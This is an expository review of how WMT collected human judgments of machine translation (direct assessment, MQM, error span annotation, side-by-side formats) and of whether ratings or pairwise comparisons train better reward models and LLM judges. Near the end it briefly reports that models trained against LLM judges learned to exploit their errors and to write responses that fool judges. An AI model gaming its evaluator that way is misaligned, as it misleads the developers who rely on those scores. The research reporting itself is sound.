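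For five of the directions out of English in 2017, WMT had too few repeated scores to average, so the organizers turned the scores into comparisons. When two translations of the same sentence had scores more than 25 points apart, they recorded the higher-scoring one as better. They left out closer pairs because those translations might have been equally good. This left 43,010 of 91,140 possible pairs, so fewer than half produced a preference, even with a 100-point scale.

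## Whether rating on a scale solved the problem

WMT kept the 0–100 scale for several years after 2017 but changed much of the rating procedure. Knowles (2021) traces the changes in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*. In 2018 WMT tried showing raters the source sentence instead of a reference translation, and in 2019 it adopted this for translations out of English. WMT could then have human translations rated as if they came from another system. In 2019 it also began showing raters whole documents, which they scored segment by segment in order.

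By 2020, raters were scoring machine translation systems above some of the human translators, so either the systems had become better than professionals or the raters were missing differences in quality.

### Professional translators mark the errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators judge WMT's 2020 translations again, with the source and the whole document in view. They used ten sets of English-to-German translations, three of them by people, and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, two of them by people.

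The translators didn't give scores. They marked errors under a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). For each segment, a rater highlights up to five errors and gives each a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes, and minor errors are small imperfections. A fixed scheme turns the marks into penalty points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
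| Text too garbled to separate its errors | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |

A perfect segment gets 0 points, and a segment with one major mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a wrong quotation mark gets 5 + 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.1.

Freitag and colleagues had to choose the weights, and they tried several sets. For each set, they resampled the test segments 10,000 times and counted how often the ten systems came out in exactly the same order. With the set they chose, the order was the same 39% of the time for German and 28% for Chinese. They also wanted the ranking to match one from a second group of professional translators, who had simply scored each segment from 0 to 6.

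Under MQM, every human translation scored better than every machine system. For English to German, the human translations averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 error points per segment, and the best machine system averaged 2.02. For Chinese to English, the human translations averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine system 5.03. WMT had scored only the second of those two Chinese–English human translations, and had ranked it last of nine.

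Crowd workers also scored the translations from 0 to 6. The published averages show how many pairs of systems each method put in the opposite order from MQM:

| Judgments | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's official 2020 scores | 16 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Professional translators, 0 to 6 | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45, with one tie |

WMT's Chinese–English ranking was no closer to MQM's than a random ordering, which would get about half of the pairs wrong. Much of the disagreement came from the one human translation. Among the machine systems alone, WMT and MQM disagreed on about a third of the pairs in both translation directions.

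Professionals produced nearly the same ranking with a plain 0–6 scale as they did by marking errors under MQM, which cost three times as much. The match is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the MQM weights partly to produce it. Expertise could explain the difference in results for Chinese to English, but for German the crowd workers came much closer to MQM than WMT's own mixture of researchers and translators did. The crowd workers had supplied three scores for every German segment, while WMT had fewer than one for every two segments, so some of WMT's trouble with German was probably due to too little data.

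Marking errors did have a large effect on agreement. To compare the two methods, Freitag and colleagues sorted the MQM penalties into seven bins, which match the seven points of the 0–6 scale in number:

| Agreement between professional translators | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 6 | 0.304 | 0.169 |
| MQM penalties in seven bins | 0.584 | 0.412 |

The statistic is not named, but one pair of translators had an agreement of only 0.008, which suggests that it corrects for chance. Agreement roughly doubled while the ranking of systems stayed almost the same. The professionals who scored Chinese–English translations from 0 to 6 agreed less than WMT's raters had in most of the ranking years, but their scores still ranked the systems in the same order as MQM.

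### Why repeatable scores can be wrong

To make one of the three German human translations, linguists reworded an existing translation as much as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures. It came last of the ten in WMT's scores but third under MQM. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

Repeating the evaluation wouldn't reveal a preference that most raters share. Suppose a rater's score is the sum of the translation's real quality, a shared liking for literal wording, and the rater's own random error. Call the variances of these three parts $Q$, $B$ and $E$, and assume that the parts are independent. If two separate panels of $n$ raters average their scores, then

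$$\text{correlation between panels} = \frac{Q+B}{Q+B+E/n}, \qquad \text{correlation with quality} = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{Q+B+E/n}}.$$

With $Q = B = 1$ and $E = 4$, these are the results:

| Raters per panel | Correlation between panels | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Averaging the scores of 15 raters makes them highly repeatable, and adding more raters after that barely improves accuracy. The original case for direct assessment relied on a second group of raters being able to reproduce the scores. That is good evidence that $E/n$ is small, but it doesn't show how large $B$ is.

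The automatic metrics entered in the 2020 contest provide some outside evidence that MQM was more accurate than WMT's human scores. For German, their average correlation was 0.88 with the MQM ranking and 0.54 with WMT's. For Chinese to English the figures were 0.55 and 0.32, though with so few systems those could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the metrics matched MQM better than WMT's human scores did. WMT could therefore have marked some metrics down for rankings that were correct.

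MQM still relies on the assumptions that professional translators know what matters and that one mistranslation is as bad as five awkward phrases. A publisher of novels might disagree with the second assumption.

### Scores that depend on the rest of the batch

Direct assessment needed every system in each batch to keep a system's result from depending on its competitors. WMT could no longer fill batches that way when it switched to whole documents, because a batch held only about 100 segments, while a document often had more than ten and a contest often had ten or more systems. In the 2019 English–Lithuanian contest, one system appeared in 51 batches and shared only 23 to 31 of them with any given competitor.

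Standardization again made a translation's score depend on the other translations it was judged with. Knowles gives an example with batches of four scores, in which a rater gives the same translation a raw score of 50 each time. Its z-score is 0 if the other three scores are 25, 50 and 75, 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. For part of WMT's data, the records identified the batch but not the rater, so WMT standardized each batch separately even when one person had rated several.

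To see how much this mattered, Knowles recomputed the rankings from 2018 to 2020 after deleting some of the scores. If standardization corrected only for harsh and lenient raters, deleting one system wouldn't change the order of the others. This table shows how many contests had a change in that order:

| Scores deleted | Separate sentences (21 contests) | Whole documents (25 contests) |
|---|---|---|
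| Human translations | 4 | 18 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 | 18 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 | 17 |

Many of the changes were small, such as two close systems swapping ranks. But deleting the human translations also changed the groups of statistically tied systems in 12 of the 25 whole-document contests, compared with 1 of the 21 others.

Deleting scores also leaves less data, which could itself change the results, so Knowles lowered the human translations' scores instead. In the 2020 English–German contest, two systems called AFRL and PROMT_NMT started out tied. When Knowles divided the human translations' raw scores by 1.5 and left both systems' raw scores unchanged, AFRL was significantly better. Dividing by 2 made PROMT_NMT significantly better, and dividing by 4 made them tied again.

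Documents also differ in difficulty, and WMT's raters didn't judge every system on the same documents. Knowles's simplest proposal was to have them do so. Another was to give all raters a common batch and use it to estimate how harsh each rater was, though a rater might behave differently on other material. Knowles and Chi-kiu Lo later returned to calibration. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that work as finding that scores given in isolation are noisy and that raters who see more context give better calibrated scores.

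### Error span annotation and the return of the shared screen

MQM is too expensive to use for every language pair in a contest. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cheaper compromise called ESA, which WMT adopted for that year's contest (*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). The rater highlights errors and labels each one minor or major, but doesn't choose a category, then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. No formula connects the marks to the score. Marking the errors first is meant to make the rater notice them before choosing a number.

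WMT used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025, and MQM for the other two. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers dropped the checks that used damaged translations because they were costly and unreliable. Instead, every rater for a language completed the same control task once, much as Knowles had suggested, and two raters judged each segment.

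Having raters mark errors didn't by itself give them a common standard. A researcher who reviewed the 2025 English–Serbian judgments found nonexistent words that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as errors. Some systems had written in the Latin alphabet when WMT had asked for Cyrillic. Raters often marked every word of these translations as an error, but gave them scores from 10 to 90. The guidelines evidently hadn't made clear how much to lower the score for the wrong alphabet.

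Other recent studies also find that people mark different errors:

- *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares separate rounds of human marking on WMT's 2023 test set. The overlap between the highlighted passages reached at most 0.51, where 1 would mean identical highlighting.
- *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that WMT's ESA raters caught only 21% of the errors marked under a more detailed procedure. The more detailed procedure caught 90% of theirs.
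- In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), ten raters used ESA on English–Korean translations, and Krippendorff's α stayed below 0.25 in every condition.

The Korean study also bears on validity. It used documents assembled from segments translated by different systems, so names and levels of politeness could change partway through. The researchers chose Korean because they expected such inconsistencies to be easiest to notice there, but ESA scores did not reflect them. Raters can still judge a document one segment at a time when they can see all of it.

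WMT (2026) planned "contrastive human evaluation" for 2026, and its page for automatic metrics specifies contrastive ESA. As in the ranking years, the rater sees several translations of the same source on one screen, but marks errors in each and scores each from 0 to 100. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 released judgments for 48 systems, with 561,481 marked errors. Only 19.2% of the translated segments in its analysis had more than one judgment, so most of the data can't show whether a second rater would have agreed.

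Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on English–Japanese translations from the 2025 contest, with professional translators as raters. Each rater saw one, two, three or four translations at a time:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two raters' scores | Average gap between one rater's two scores | Errors marked per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
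| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Rating three translations at a time took 31% less time and made raters agree slightly more with each other, but it didn't make them more consistent with themselves. They also marked fewer errors, which may explain some of the time saved. Even at best, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average. That is too much to tell systems apart well, since only 19 points separated the best of the ten systems from the worst.

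In a smaller trial, the researchers showed raters one translation at a time and only improved the instructions. They described what each range of scores meant, limited scores to steps of 5 and added a better tutorial. The average gap between raters' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4, almost as much as it fell with three translations on screen.

Showing translations side by side on one screen brings back some of the bias that direct assessment was meant to remove. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when it appeared beside stronger ones. The neighbors are chosen at random, so this effect is spread over all the systems, and half a point is small compared with most of the gaps between them.

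### The same translators in three formats

Most of these comparisons change the raters or the translations along with the method. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, came closer to isolating the format. They took Chinese–English and English–German news translations from WMT's 2023 contest and had the same three professional translators judge each document in three ways:

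- In ordinary MQM, the rater saw one translation and marked its errors.
- In side-by-side MQM, the rater saw two translations and marked the errors in both.
- In side-by-side ranking, the rater saw two translations and chose one as better or much better, or called them about the same, without marking anything.

Song and colleagues turned every result into a preference for one translation or a tie, so they could use the same measure of agreement throughout. This table gives Krippendorff's α:

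| Format | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MQM | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Side-by-side MQM | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Side-by-side ranking | 0.238 | 0.240 |

The only sizable difference in agreement is for side-by-side MQM in German. Agreement was higher with plain ranking than with ordinary MQM by only 0.020 and 0.005. Song and colleagues present higher agreement as a main finding, but they give no margins of error for these figures, and they write in their discussion of the study's limits that the side-by-side formats "do not significantly increase" agreement among experts.

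The study has other weaknesses. The researchers collected the ordinary MQM judgments in 2023 and the others in 2024, so the translators had an extra year of practice when they made the later judgments. The German data had only 104 segments. For Chinese, the researchers excluded one translator who had marked far more errors than the rest, which left 220 of 377 segments.

The effect of showing both translations on one screen is clearer in how raters treated shared errors. Two translations of a sentence often share wording, and sometimes a mistake. When Chinese–English raters marked an error in shared wording, they marked it in both translations only 27% of the time under ordinary MQM, compared with 68% under side-by-side MQM. For German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. Under ordinary MQM, raters often penalized one system for a mistake but not the other, and so recorded a preference that came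 only from inattention. Ties were correspondingly rare under ordinary MQM, at about 7%. Under side-by-side MQM, they rose to 17% for Chinese and 12% for German, and under ranking they were 19% and 16%.

The researchers estimated that side-by-side ranking cost about a third less than MQM. Ranking also worked well for comparing systems. They tested five pairs of systems in each direction, and ranking showed a significant difference (p < 0.05) in eight of the ten, while each MQM format showed one in six. The same system came out ahead in all three formats in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, ranking put the other system ahead of the one that led in both MQM formats, but the difference in ranking wasn't significant. These results give little support, at least for average quality, to Song and colleagues' worry that ranking is too coarse to catch subtle differences.

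The format mattered more for single segments. Ordinary MQM and side-by-side ranking gave the same result, counting ties, for only about 55% of the pairs of translated segments, even though the same three people had judged them. Side-by-side MQM matched the ranking on 63%.

### Difficulty, expertise and format

Song and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of systems that an automatic metric couldn't significantly separate. That probably explains why professional translators reached an α of only 0.24, even though they compared just two translations at a time and could see the document. In 2016, WMT's researchers averaged a κ of 0.357 while ranking up to five translations. The two measures aren't identical, but better raters and an easier task didn't make up for the translations being closer in quality. In Song and colleagues' study, agreement under ordinary MQM was lowest for the two top systems,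 at 0.156 for Chinese and 0.115 for German.

WMT's 2025 results have a similar pattern. The table compares the gap between the best and worst system's average ESA score with the correlation between raters on the control task:

| Direction | Raters | Gap between best and worst system | Correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 77.6 | 0.96 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 4 | 93.2 | 0.85 |
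| English–Icelandic | 5 | 77.0 | 0.69 |
| English–Ukrainian | 2 | 10.5 | 0.64 |
| English–Serbian | 4 | 52.4 | 0.57 |
| English–Estonian | 8 | 50.7 | 0.53 |
| English–Italian | 7 | 26.0 | 0.51 |
| English–Russian | 6 | 27.2 | 0.36 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 7 | 12.8 | 0.35 |
| English–Japanese | 40 | 21.4 | 0.28 |
| English–Chinese | 39 | 17.9 | 0.23 |
| English–Maasai | 4 | 9.3 | 0.17 |

Two other directions had a single rater each. Agreement follows the gap closely, except for English to Ukrainian, which had only two raters. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.77. The Chinese and Japanese raters were professional translators or linguists with experience of this work, but their agreement was near the bottom. For Maasai, nearly everything scored close to zero, including the human translation, so there were few differences in quality for raters to agree on.

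This would happen even if raters were equally careful everywhere. Suppose the errors in each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Two raters' scores will then have a correlation of 0.80 if the translations' real quality has a standard deviation of 30 points, but only 0.22 if that standard deviation is 8 points.

The same reasoning helps reconcile Freitag's results with Song's. MQM roughly doubled agreement in Freitag's study, but ordinary MQM was no better than plain ranking in Song's. Freitag and colleagues measured whether raters gave a translation similar penalties, while Song and colleagues measured whether raters preferred the same one of two translations. Suppose one rater gives two translations of an easy sentence 1 and 2 penalty points, and two translations of a hard sentence 11 and 14. A second rater gives 2 and 1, then 14 and 11. For each translation, both raters'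 penalties fall into the same bin, so they agree perfectly by Freitag's measure, even though they disagree both times about which translation is better. Marking errors probably helps people agree on how bad a translation is, but helps much less with choosing between two that are about equally good.

No experiment has varied the format, the raters and the translations together, so we can't calculate what share of the disagreement each one causes. For preferences between similar translations, the closeness of the translations seems to matter most. In Song and colleagues' study, showing raters two outputs instead of one raised α by between 0.005 and 0.12, depending on the language and on whether raters also marked errors. The effect of expertise is less clear. It raised agreement when the alternative was careless crowd work, as in 2013, but the translators in Song and colleagues' study were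 about as expert as WMT could hope to hire, and they still disagreed on a large share of the pairs. The most visible effect of expertise was on the ranking, where in 2020 it moved the Chinese–English human translation from last place to ahead of every machine.

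## Ratings and comparisons tested as training signals

WMT used human judgments to rank systems. A model trained on such judgments has to learn what makes one output better than another, so the best format for evaluation may not be the best for training. Developers of language models mostly collect comparisons, and the usual reason is that people use rating scales inconsistently. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still gives the explanation that only the difference between two rewards matters, so nobody has to give consistent absolute ratings.

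Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested that assumption on machine translation. Kreutzer and Riezler had tried to improve an online shop's translation system with 148,000 five-star ratings from its users, with disappointing results. They suspected the ratings were too unreliable, so they wanted to know which kind of feedback people give most reliably and whether reliability matters for training.

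### 800 translations, rated and compared

The researchers had two neural systems translate German transcripts of TED talks into English. They picked 400 sentences for which the two translations had similar lengths but very different scores on chrF, an automatic metric that counts short runs of characters shared with a reference translation. Sixteen people rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Another 14 saw the translations as 400 pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". All the raters were university students who knew both languages well. They saw the German source but no reference, and the instructions didn't define quality. A quarter of the pairs, and the translations in them, appeared twice.

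The pairs were chosen for a clear difference in chrF, which should have made them easier to compare than most pairs in preference data, where both outputs often come from the same model. But a gap in chrF didn't guarantee a difference that readers cared about. In one pair, the main difference was that plans "offered the people something" in the first translation and "offered people anything" in the second. The published mean and spread for this pair fit an 8–6 split, with nobody choosing "no preference".

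Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

| Judgments included | Ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, all judgments | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Between raters, after standardizing each rater's scores | 0.282 | not possible |
| Between raters, self-consistent raters only | 0.506 (8 of 16 raters) | 0.391 (5 of 14 raters) |
| Between raters, most disputed items removed | 0.324 | 0.352 |
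| Within raters, average | 0.401 | 0.509 |

With all judgments included, raters agreed almost equally on ratings and pairs. Standardizing the ratings improved agreement, and this was the only statistically significant difference in agreement among raw ratings, standardized ratings and pairs. Individual raters were more consistent on pairs, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). Raters also found pairs slightly easier, scoring them 5.7 on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), compared with 4.8 for ratings.

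Ratings had a large advantage over pairwise comparisons only after the researchers removed inconsistent raters, using a different cutoff for each task. Raters who scored single translations had to agree with their own earlier answers at an α of at least 0.49, and raters who compared pairs had to reach 0.66. When the researchers removed disputed items instead, comparisons did slightly better than ratings.

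Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), members of the group, later summarized the results in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*. They quote only the filtered figures, 0.51 and 0.39, and conclude that the common belief that pairs are easier to judge "turned out to be false for the task of machine translation". The full table supports a weaker claim, that pairs had no clear advantage. They also link the 0.39 to removing disputed translations, but in the original table that figure comes from removing raters.

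The two α values measure different things, as Freitag's and Song's results do. Raters who scored single translations could agree on which sentences were translated badly, while raters who compared pairs could agree only on which translation of a sentence was better, which is harder to judge. The researchers could have checked how often two raters' scores put the translations of a sentence in the same order, as WMT did in 2007, but the paper doesn't report this.

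### From judgments to better translations

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the pairs. For the ratings, they standardized each rater's scores, averaged them for each translation and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. If $s_i$ is the result for translation $y_i$ of sentence $x_i$, the reward model $r$ minimizes the average squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i - r(x_i,y_i)\big)^2.$$

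For the pairs, the Bradley–Terry model was fitted to the share of raters who preferred each translation instead of a single winner. Training on a pair that split the raters evenly would therefore move the two translations' rewards closer together.

A thousand judged translations are very few for training a neural network, so the researchers added 90,000 machine translations of other texts. They scored these automatically against references and drew about 80% of the training batches from them.

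They tested the reward models on 1,314 new translations by correlating the rewards with translation edit rate (TER), the amount of editing needed to turn a translation into the reference. A good translation needs few edits, so a good reward model's rewards have a strongly negative correlation with TER. They then used each reward model to train a translation system. The system produced five translations of a sentence, the reward model scored them, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. The table gives the system's final score on BLEU, the word-sequence metric, which runs from 0 to 100. Before this training, the system scored 27.0.

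| Source of the judgments | Correlation with TER, ratings | Correlation with TER, pairs | BLEU, ratings | BLEU, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | −0.219 | −0.131 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Self-consistent human raters only | −0.234 | −0.126 | 28.1 | not reported |
| Simulated from automatic scores | −0.257 | −0.131 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

Ratings did better than pairwise comparisons on both tests. They improved the system by 1.1 BLEU points versus 0.8, a statistically significant difference. The system reached only 27.5 BLEU when trained directly on the logged ratings, without a reward model. Training on human translations of TED talks could improve it by up to 7 points.

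Kreutzer and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that reliability explains the advantage of ratings, although they argue that reliable feedback leads to better reward models and so to better translations. In the simulation, both the ratings and the preferences came from the same automatic scores, with no human inconsistency, but ratings still did better by about the same margin. Removing inconsistent raters raised agreement on the ratings from 0.282 to 0.506 without changing the BLEU score. For pairs, agreement rose from 0.239 to 0.391, and the reward model got slightly worse. Removing raters left fewer judgments to average, which may have canceled out some of the benefit.

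The advantage of ratings may have come from how the researchers set up the training and the test. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards for translations of the same sentence, so training on pairs doesn't teach a reward model to score a good translation of one sentence above a bad translation of another. But the researchers apparently calculated the correlation with TER across translations of many different sentences, which favors reward models that can do this. This ability also mattered in the final training, because the researchers subtracted a running average of earlier rewards, which came from other sentences.

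The simulated preferences were also rather weak. The researchers generated them by using two translations' automatic scores as rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the scores run from 0 to 1, a translation scoring 0.40 is preferred to one scoring 0.30 only 52.5% of the time, and even a perfect translation is preferred to a worthless one only 73% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that these preferences carried less information than those from several raters. The extra training data for the pairwise reward model apparently used similar preferences, so this weakness could also have affected the results with human raters.

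The experiment is hard to generalize from for other reasons too. The 90,000 automatic scores far outnumbered the human judgments, and the paper reports no reward model trained on the automatic scores alone, so we can't tell how much of the 1.1-point gain came from the human judgments. No human raters judged whether the final translations were better. The raters were students, there was only one task, and the reward model was a small recurrent network, whereas developers now start from a large language model that already captures much of what makes text good. The experiment shows that a few hundred rated translations can be useful for training and that the preference for comparisons needs evidence, but it doesn't show that ratings are better in general.

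### Ratings and preferences for the same chatbot responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test at NVIDIA, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters saw a prompt with two responses and first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither response was valid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

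Raw agreement on the preferences was 0.489, using a version of κ that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. For each pair, Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgments and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. That raised κ to 0.843, and dropping pairs whose average preference was close to zero raised it to 0.878. They present this as good evidence of reliability, but κ would rise under almost any procedure that discards disagreeing judgments. The 0.878 therefore doesn't show how well the raters agreed before this filtering.

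They trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of cases in which the reward model scores the better response higher, averaged over four categories of prompt:

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
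| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

For the weighted preferences, Wang and colleagues multiplied the usual Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair with a "much better" response counted three times as much as one with a "slightly better" response. The weighting nearly closed the gap with ratings. The remaining 0.3 points could easily be noise, since a score near 93% on about 3,000 prompts has a standard error of roughly half a point. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters little if training uses all the information the raters gave.

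Using both formats worked best, and a further adjustment to the combined model brought its score to 94.1. Preferences correlated strongly with differences in helpfulness ratings (0.90), but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. In early experiments, preferences derived from the ratings worked less well than preferences the raters had stated themselves.

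Raters saw both responses when they rated them, so their ratings probably already reflected some comparison. The experiment therefore wasn't a clean test of rating one response at a time. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), uses preferences, and its conventional reward models use the weighted loss.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) compared ratings with preferences by training 40 smaller language models on the same NVIDIA data. Ratings produced the better reward model in 37 cases, often by a wide margin. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the reward model scored 83.2 on RewardBench when trained on ratings and 68.7 when trained on preferences.

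But the conditions were unequal. The rating models were trained on five scores per response, with two passes through the data. The preference models got one pass, with only the direction of each preference and without the pairs that raters couldn't separate. The rating models also needed some preference data at the end to weight the five qualities. Ahrabian and colleagues report that training on preferences was unstable, and several of the models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. When Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the direction of the preferences alone, it lost only 1.5 points, so most of the gap in the smaller models probably came from training problems. Ratings may still be the safer choice for someone training a small reward model.

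### Adding the size of the difference

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why the strength of a preference matters. Suppose model A wins on one prompt by correcting a dangerous medical error, while model B wins on two others with slightly better wording. One developer might care most about the medical error and want A, while another might care most about wording and want B. Both would prefer the same response on every prompt, so their comparison data would be identical. An algorithm that uses only this data must select the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them. Graham and colleagues had earlier raised a similar objection to WMT's rankings.

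In principle, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the size of a difference between two responses from how often people choose each one. But it would give about the same value to fixing an obvious spelling mistake as to replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice, because nearly everyone would prefer the better response in both cases. Preference datasets also usually have only one judgment per pair, which is too few to measure how often people choose each response.

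Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such amounts, though no money changed hands. Naming an amount reportedly added about 6–10% to the time per pair. Whitfill and Slocum standardized each rater's amounts and trained models so that the difference between two rewards matched the amount. They compared this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on plain choices without a separate reward model.

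In one experiment, raters chose between two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favored the rater's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for plain choices. In a full training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the results were less impressive:

| Test | Plain choices | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
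| Picks the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same test, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same test, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Both models scored close to chance on the first test, and both lost to GPT-4 in nearly all comparisons. Training on the size of the differences shifted the model towards those that raters valued most, at the expense of style. This suggests that it is worth asking raters how large a difference is, but it isn't evidence for rating responses separately, because the raters were still comparing two responses.

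### Experts on 150 paintings

The best recent evidence for comparisons comes from Chinese painting rather than translation. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert scored paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of the same paintings on those qualities, with ties allowed.

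The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of 50 paintings and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. W was also higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of quality and kind of painting.

The experts made 45,900 comparisons but gave only 3,750 ratings. For each quality, an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others, so small errors in the comparisons could cancel out. A five-point scale also leaves many of the 50 paintings tied. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they used equal numbers of comparisons and ratings, so the extra data can't fully explain it. But collecting that many comparisons would be expensive for most training data.

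Comparisons alone provide no absolute scale, so the researchers set one using the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. They then used the comparisons to determine the order.

They also trained a model that can read images to score paintings, using labels it had produced itself. Before this training, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.504 with the experts' combined scores. Training on its own ratings raised this to 0.557, training on its own preferences raised it to 0.628, and training on preferences converted into scores raised it to 0.709. The experts' combined scores were ordered using comparisons, which may have favored the models trained on comparisons. Because the labels came from the model itself, the result doesn't show that training on human preferences would have the same advantage over training on human ratings.

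### When the judge is a language model

Developers increasingly have language models judge responses, both for training and for evaluation. Researchers can cheaply have these models judge the same responses in different formats, but the results may not carry over to people.

In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models to grade chatbot responses in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5. The models' grades matched the human preference (win, loss or tie) 10 to 18 percentage points more often when they graded two responses together than when they saw each response alone. GPT-4.1's match rate rose from 42% to 59%. Showing the models a second response helped more than giving them three graded examples. The human raters had also seen both responses while grading, and they reached an average α of 0.84, far above anything WMT reported. But they also had detailed criteria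 for every grade and had passed a screening test, so we can't tell how much seeing both responses contributed to their agreement.

Comparing responses directly can also make a judge more easily swayed by style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four language models judge pairs of responses, then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The rewritten response won about 35% of the time when the judges compared the two directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored each one separately.

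That stability may come partly from scores being less sensitive to any difference, good or bad. On responses that Tripathi and colleagues had designed to follow instructions equally well, separate scores were tied 85–93% of the time, while direct comparisons were tied only 2–7% of the time. But in another test, where the assertive response broke one or more of the instructions, separate scores still identified the better response reliably. Direct comparisons became much less accurate because irrelevant differences of style influenced them more than the instructions did.

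Small judges may have the opposite problem. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) reports that small models came close to random guessing when they scored a model's reasoning one example at a time, but remained stable when they compared two. Training on pairs can reduce this weakness in a judge that will later judge single responses. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes doing this with pairs of responses that differ only in whether they meet a certain criterion. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used only preference pairs to train a judge that scores single responses from 0 to 10. Such a judge can't favor a response because of the order in which responses appear, which is a common fault of judges that compare two.

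In at least one test of the whole training process, the format of the judgments mattered less than whether the judge reasoned before answering. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used judges that either scored single responses or compared pairs. In both formats, language models trained with a non-reasoning judge learned to exploit its errors. Those trained with a reasoning judge did well according to a stronger judge, though partly by learning to write responses that fool judges. Comparisons also took much more computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses.

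## What the WMT case implies for collecting preference data

WMT's history suggests an argument about preference data, which goes roughly like this:

1. WMT's raters agreed only weakly when they compared translations.
2. The comparison format was one of the causes.
3. WMT did better with another format.
4. Developers of language models collect preference data in much the same way.
5. So they should expect the same trouble and consider the same remedies.

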